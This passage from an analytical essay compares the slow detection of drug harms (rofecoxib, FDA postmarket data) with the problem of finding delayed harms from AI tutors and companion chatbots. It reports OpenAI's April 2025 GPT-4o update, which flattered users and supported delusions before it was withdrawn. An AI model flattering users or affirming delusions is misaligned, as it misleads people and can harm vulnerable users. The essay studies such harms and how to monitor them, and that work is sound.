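Evidence on preferences and well-being over a similar period is much thinner. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots heavily at first tended to keep doing so. They also became more likely to use the chatbots for companionship and disclosed more to them, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had done so at the start. This fits the worry that attachment can grow out of ordinary use.

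People who were using the chatbots more at the second survey had lower well-being, after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to the chatbots, as it may have in the four-week ChatGPT trial.

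The predicted effect of early use was tiny. A person whose initial use was one standard deviation above average was expected to have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued heavy use. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being.

Even this result is uncertain because 63% of participants dropped out. Most of them had left the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Heavier users were less likely to return, with odds about 37% lower for each standard deviation of additional initial use, and so were people with higher initial well-being. The survey therefore lost many of the heaviest users, who would be the most likely to show harm. The researchers applied a statistical correction based on what they knew about the dropouts, but it can't fully replace the missing answers.

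Two surveys a year apart also can't show when a harm began, because a change in month one would look the same in the second survey as a change in month eleven. By the first survey, half the participants had used the site for more than a year and all had used it for at least a month, so for many of them an early effect would already have occurred. A better study would recruit people in their first week of use and survey them every month.

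### Where the delays came from

The long delays in these studies have several different causes:

| Evidence | Observed timing | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly exams in China | Small loss in month 1, full loss by about month 6 | Slow accumulation, as use increased and gaps in learning built up |
| Entrance exams in China | Full loss after about 2 years | Late measurement, because the exams cover years of work |
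| ALEKS study time and test scores | Steady growth over 11 quarters | Probably more students using AI, rather than slow harm to each one |
| Polish colonoscopies | Lower detection, averaged over the first 3 months | Unclear, because there was no month-by-month comparison |
| Character.AI survey | Weak link with lower well-being after 12 months | Unclear, because there were only two surveys |

None of these studies clearly shows late onset, where people use AI for months without measurable harm and only then are harmed. The skill losses that researchers have observed so far were either measurable within a few months or found in studies that didn't establish when they began. The hypothetical AI tutor, whose users show no measurable harm for 26 weeks, is therefore a harder case than any of these losses.

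Delayed harms to skills are easier to detect than delayed harms to preferences and beliefs. Schools already set monthly closed-book exams, so the Chinese researchers could go back through the results once they knew who had used AI. Nobody keeps monthly records of how much people want human company or how well they judge evidence. The Character.AI survey couldn't have distinguished a harm of that kind that took a year to begin from one that began in the first month.

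## Products whose harms were found after release

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms that are discovered late. They require trials before a medicine goes on sale, but they know that trials miss some dangers, so they keep monitoring the medicine once the public is taking it. A company that releases an AI product before anyone knows its long-term effects would need similar monitoring.

### Why trials before approval miss some harms

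Most of the trials behind American drug approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to Fortune (2017). An international guideline, published by the American and Japanese regulators (the FDA and the PMDA), covers drugs that people will take for years. Under it, 300 to 600 patients who take the drug for six months are usually enough, and 100 who take it for a year are acceptable.

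Among 100 patients taking a drug, a side effect that 5% of people develop within a year is almost certain to appear at least once. If one person in 1,000 develops it, the chance of seeing even one case is about 10%. A single case is also weak evidence that the drug caused it when people who never took the drug get the same illness.

Trial patients are also often unlike ordinary patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026), a review of American drug surveillance, cites a study which found that most patients with depression at an ordinary outpatient practice would not have qualified for a typical antidepressant trial.

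### How regulators monitor drugs after approval

Much of the monitoring starts with case reports. A doctor or patient who suspects a drug has caused a problem can report it to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. In Britain and the European Union, an upside-down black triangle marks medicines under extra monitoring, including many new ones, so that people know to report any suspected side effects.

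Analysts then look for problems that come up unusually often with one drug. Suppose heart attacks make up 1% of all reports in the database but 5% of the reports about a new drug. This difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the risk, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug. Publicity about a side effect also brings in more reports of it. Most reactions never reach the database. Omachonu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies in which the median share that went unreported was 94%.

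Registries avoid some of these problems by following everyone who has a certain disease or takes a certain drug, whether or not anything goes wrong. Other systems link prescriptions to later diagnoses. The FDA's Sentinel system does this with insurance claims and health records, so it can count the people who took a drug and stayed well. But researchers still use linked records mainly to check suspicions raised by case reports. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators for Drug Safety* (2025) describes the search for unsuspected harms in these records as still experimental, after 43 published studies of American claims data in 20 years.

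All of these methods work poorly for psychiatric drugs, whose side effects are the closest medical parallel to the harms people fear from AI. Omachonu and colleagues point out that no laboratory test detects changes in mood, motivation or thinking, and that insurance claims record few symptoms. Some effects also take years to appear. About a quarter of people on antipsychotics have tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. When it develops gradually, patients and doctors are unlikely to blame a drug the patient started years before.

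It can also be hard to tell whether a drug or the illness it treats caused a harm. In the first year that esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, was on the market, suicidal thoughts appeared in reports about it far more often than in reports about other drugs. But doctors prescribe esketamine to people whose depression other drugs have failed to relieve, and many of them would have had such thoughts anyway. When researchers compared it with another antidepressant, the signal for suicidal thoughts remained, but the signals for suicide attempts and deaths disappeared. Anyone counting reports of loneliness among users of an AI companion would face the same difficulty.

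Randomized trials settled a similar question about antidepressants and young people. The FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on a placebo. Case reports alone could not have distinguished the effect of the drugs from the effects of depression.

### How long the discoveries take

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

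That figure measures the time from approval to an official action, not how long a drug takes to cause harm. It includes the time it took for enough people to start the drug, for doctors to suspect it and for the FDA to decide. It leaves out any harm that nobody has found. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the study can't show whether regulators are finding the right number of problems, and that linking more records might reveal problems sooner.

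Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times as many safety events as other drugs, after adjustment for other differences. Drugs given accelerated approval, which the FDA grants early on preliminary evidence, had about twice as many. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, perhaps because the FDA decides the clearest cases fastest.

Regulators also seem to find more safety problems when they require safety analyses after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs. Of the 13 whose follow-up studies had to include safety analyses, 12 later received a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required those analyses for drugs it already distrusted, so this evidence is only suggestive.

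### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, then a senior FDA official, told the US Senate in 2004 that the original safety data covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

The first warning came from an 8,000-patient trial that Merck ran after approval to confirm rofecoxib's benefit for the stomach. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, because that would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain. It therefore couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002. Studies of patient records had conflicting results, and Kweder explained that they were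 hard to interpret because smoking, diabetes and many other things also affect the heart.

A Merck trial testing whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent bowel polyps settled the question of whether the drug raised cardiovascular risk. Merck had randomly assigned 2,586 patients to rofecoxib or a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. The trial's safety board halted the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after selling it for five years and four months. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

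At those rates, a million people taking rofecoxib for a year would have about 7,200 extra events. But a trial would need roughly 3,400 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 100 that the guideline accepts. Individual doctors were very unlikely to notice it, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis even without the drug.

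*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, found that the drug's relative risk did not change substantially over time. Bresalier and colleagues had originally written that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months, which made the harm look delayed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected that paper in 2006, and Physician's First Watch (2006) reports that the journal's statistical consultant saw no basis for calling a shorter course safe. The journal's editor told CBS News that the harm had occurred much earlier, but Merck stood by the 18-month figure.

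If someone had pooled all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib in June 2001, they would have found a 35% higher risk of death or a cardiovascular event on the drug, with borderline statistical significance. Merck withdrew the drug more than three years later. The FDA also began discussing a study of linked records with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in 2001. David Graham, the FDA scientist in charge of the study, submitted the first draft of his report on the day of the withdrawal.

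Stopping the drug may not have ended the harm immediately, either. The final analysis was compatible with a raised risk for a year after patients took their last tablet, although the increase could have been due to chance. If the increase was real, some harm was still to come when Merck acted, even for patients who stopped taking the drug at once.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and withdrew it less than a week later. By OpenAI's account, the update had generally done well in automated tests and in a small live test, which tracked users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of its release checks.

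The GPT‑4o update began rolling out on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

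This is good evidence that visible faults can be corrected quickly. A single reply was enough to show the problem, so nobody needed a comparison group, and people could post what the chatbot had written to them.

Users had noticed a change in the chatbot, which is much easier to notice than a change in themselves. OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved but includes no measurements of its effect on people. Restoring the old model on Monday would not necessarily have reversed the harm to anyone who became surer of a delusion that weekend.

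A milder version of the same fault might have lasted much longer. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, for example, was too small for one person to trace to a chatbot. The April update was also abrupt, so users could compare Friday's answers with Wednesday's. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery over several updates, fewer people would have complained. This could easily happen by accident, because the company's early assessment was that a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem.

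OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when live tests look good. This should catch more flattery before release, but it would not reveal a slow effect on users unless somebody also measured how users changed over time.

### What drug surveillance has and AI usually lacks

Merck's drug took years to expose even though it was well suited to surveillance. A general-purpose chatbot is a much harder case:

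| What surveillance needs | Rofecoxib | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | The same molecule for five years, in a few known doses | Frequent changes, including five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year |
| Records of who was exposed | Prescriptions | Detailed logs, but the company holds them and seldom links them to outcomes |
| A recognizable outcome | Heart attacks and strokes, which doctors diagnose and record | Often none, since few institutions record lost skills or changed preferences |
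| An unexposed comparison group | Patients on a placebo or another drug | Increasingly scarce, unless the company keeps a holdout group |

An AI company could study dose far more precisely than Merck could, because its logs record every message and which version of the model answered it, while a prescription record shows only that a patient collected the tablets. But somebody else usually holds the data on outcomes, as the education bureau did in the Chinese county.

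Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that most AI testing resembles a clinical trial and has no equivalent of epidemiology or surveillance after release. They propose large panels of people who use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe what happens, with indicators of the results published regularly. They want this research to show, among other things, whether employees are losing critical skills. Panels could record both exposure and outcomes, but to detect skill loss, researchers would have to follow people for months and test them without the AI.

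### Reports of harm on social media

For now, most public tracking of AI harm depends on someone writing about the harm. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that lists more than 17,000 incidents and hazards drawn from news reports. The AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources. Both are likely to miss harms that nobody writes about.

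*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method meant to find harms before journalists do. A language model searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, picked out 575,000 about AI harms, and sorted them into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones. In a sample of 50 selected posts, only 70% actually described a harm from AI, and 45% of the full collection included ordinary user frustration.

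The method works fast when many people are upset at once. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and within days there was a jump in posts from people grieving for a chatbot they had grown attached to. The method also finds people who already believe that they are addicted to a chatbot or rely on it too much.

Slow harms are different, because the method can't detect them until people choose to disclose them. Someone who is losing a skill has to notice the loss, blame the AI and then decide to write about it. If 94% of the 200 people visibly harmed by the tutor in week 26 didn't report it, the same share as for drug reactions, there would be 12 reports among 905,000 users. There would probably be even fewer, since a lost skill is harder to notice than most drug reactions. None of Rowe and colleagues' 47 categories is named for lost skills or changed beliefs, although their category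 for over-reliance may include some cases of lost skills.

Like case reports about drugs, Reddit posts don't show how many people used the product without trouble. If posts about dependence double in a year, the risk may have doubled, or twice as many people may be using chatbots. Posts would probably also miss harms that people don't connect to the product, such as a heart attack in a 65-year-old who took rofecoxib. Rowe and colleagues present the method as a way of finding questions for closer study, and it seems useful for that.

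### The case for releasing under surveillance

The drug record is also a strong argument against just waiting. If the FDA had held back all 222 drugs for 4.2 years after it was ready to approve them, it would have delayed 151 drugs that had no safety event during the study. About half of the 71 affected drugs had their first event after 4.2 years, so their problems might still have been unknown when the wait ended. Even the earlier events might not have been discovered, because rare harms often emerge only when many people take a drug. Gans makes the same argument for learning through adoption. The FDA withdrew only 3 of the drugs for safety, so a warning was apparently enough in most cases.

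The FDA continues to oversee drugs after it approves them. For 88% of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 through 2012, the manufacturer had to carry out at least one further study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The FDA can also restrict how people get a drug. Patients can take esketamine only in certified healthcare settings, because of the risks of sedation and misuse. The FDA can lift such limits when the evidence allows. In June 2025 it removed a special safety programme for the antipsychotic clozapine, and it now relies on the drug's label.

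Even with conditions like these, it still takes years to get an answer. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early while it waited for better evidence. By August 2024, 61% of these uses had gained full approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were unresolved. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. Early access can be worth that risk for a patient with few other options, but the argument is weaker for a homework helper whose users already have textbooks and teachers.

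An AI company could reasonably release a product under surveillance if its possible harms are mild or reversible, or if the number of users grows slowly compared with the likely delay before harm appears. It would also have to measure the outcome directly. The tutoring company could admit 50,000 students and regularly test a few thousand of them without AI, along with students on a waiting list. It would record which version each student used and decide in advance what result would stop the expansion. To detect changes in preferences and beliefs, a company would first have to develop a measure that doesn't depend on users noticing the change.

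Someone outside the company should also be able to see the results. Kweder told the Senate that Merck or Pfizer, which made a competing drug, had directly or indirectly sponsored many of the studies that used patient records to assess heart risk. A company that monitors its own products for harm has a similar interest in the results, and early evidence about a slow harm will usually be ambiguous enough to interpret either way.
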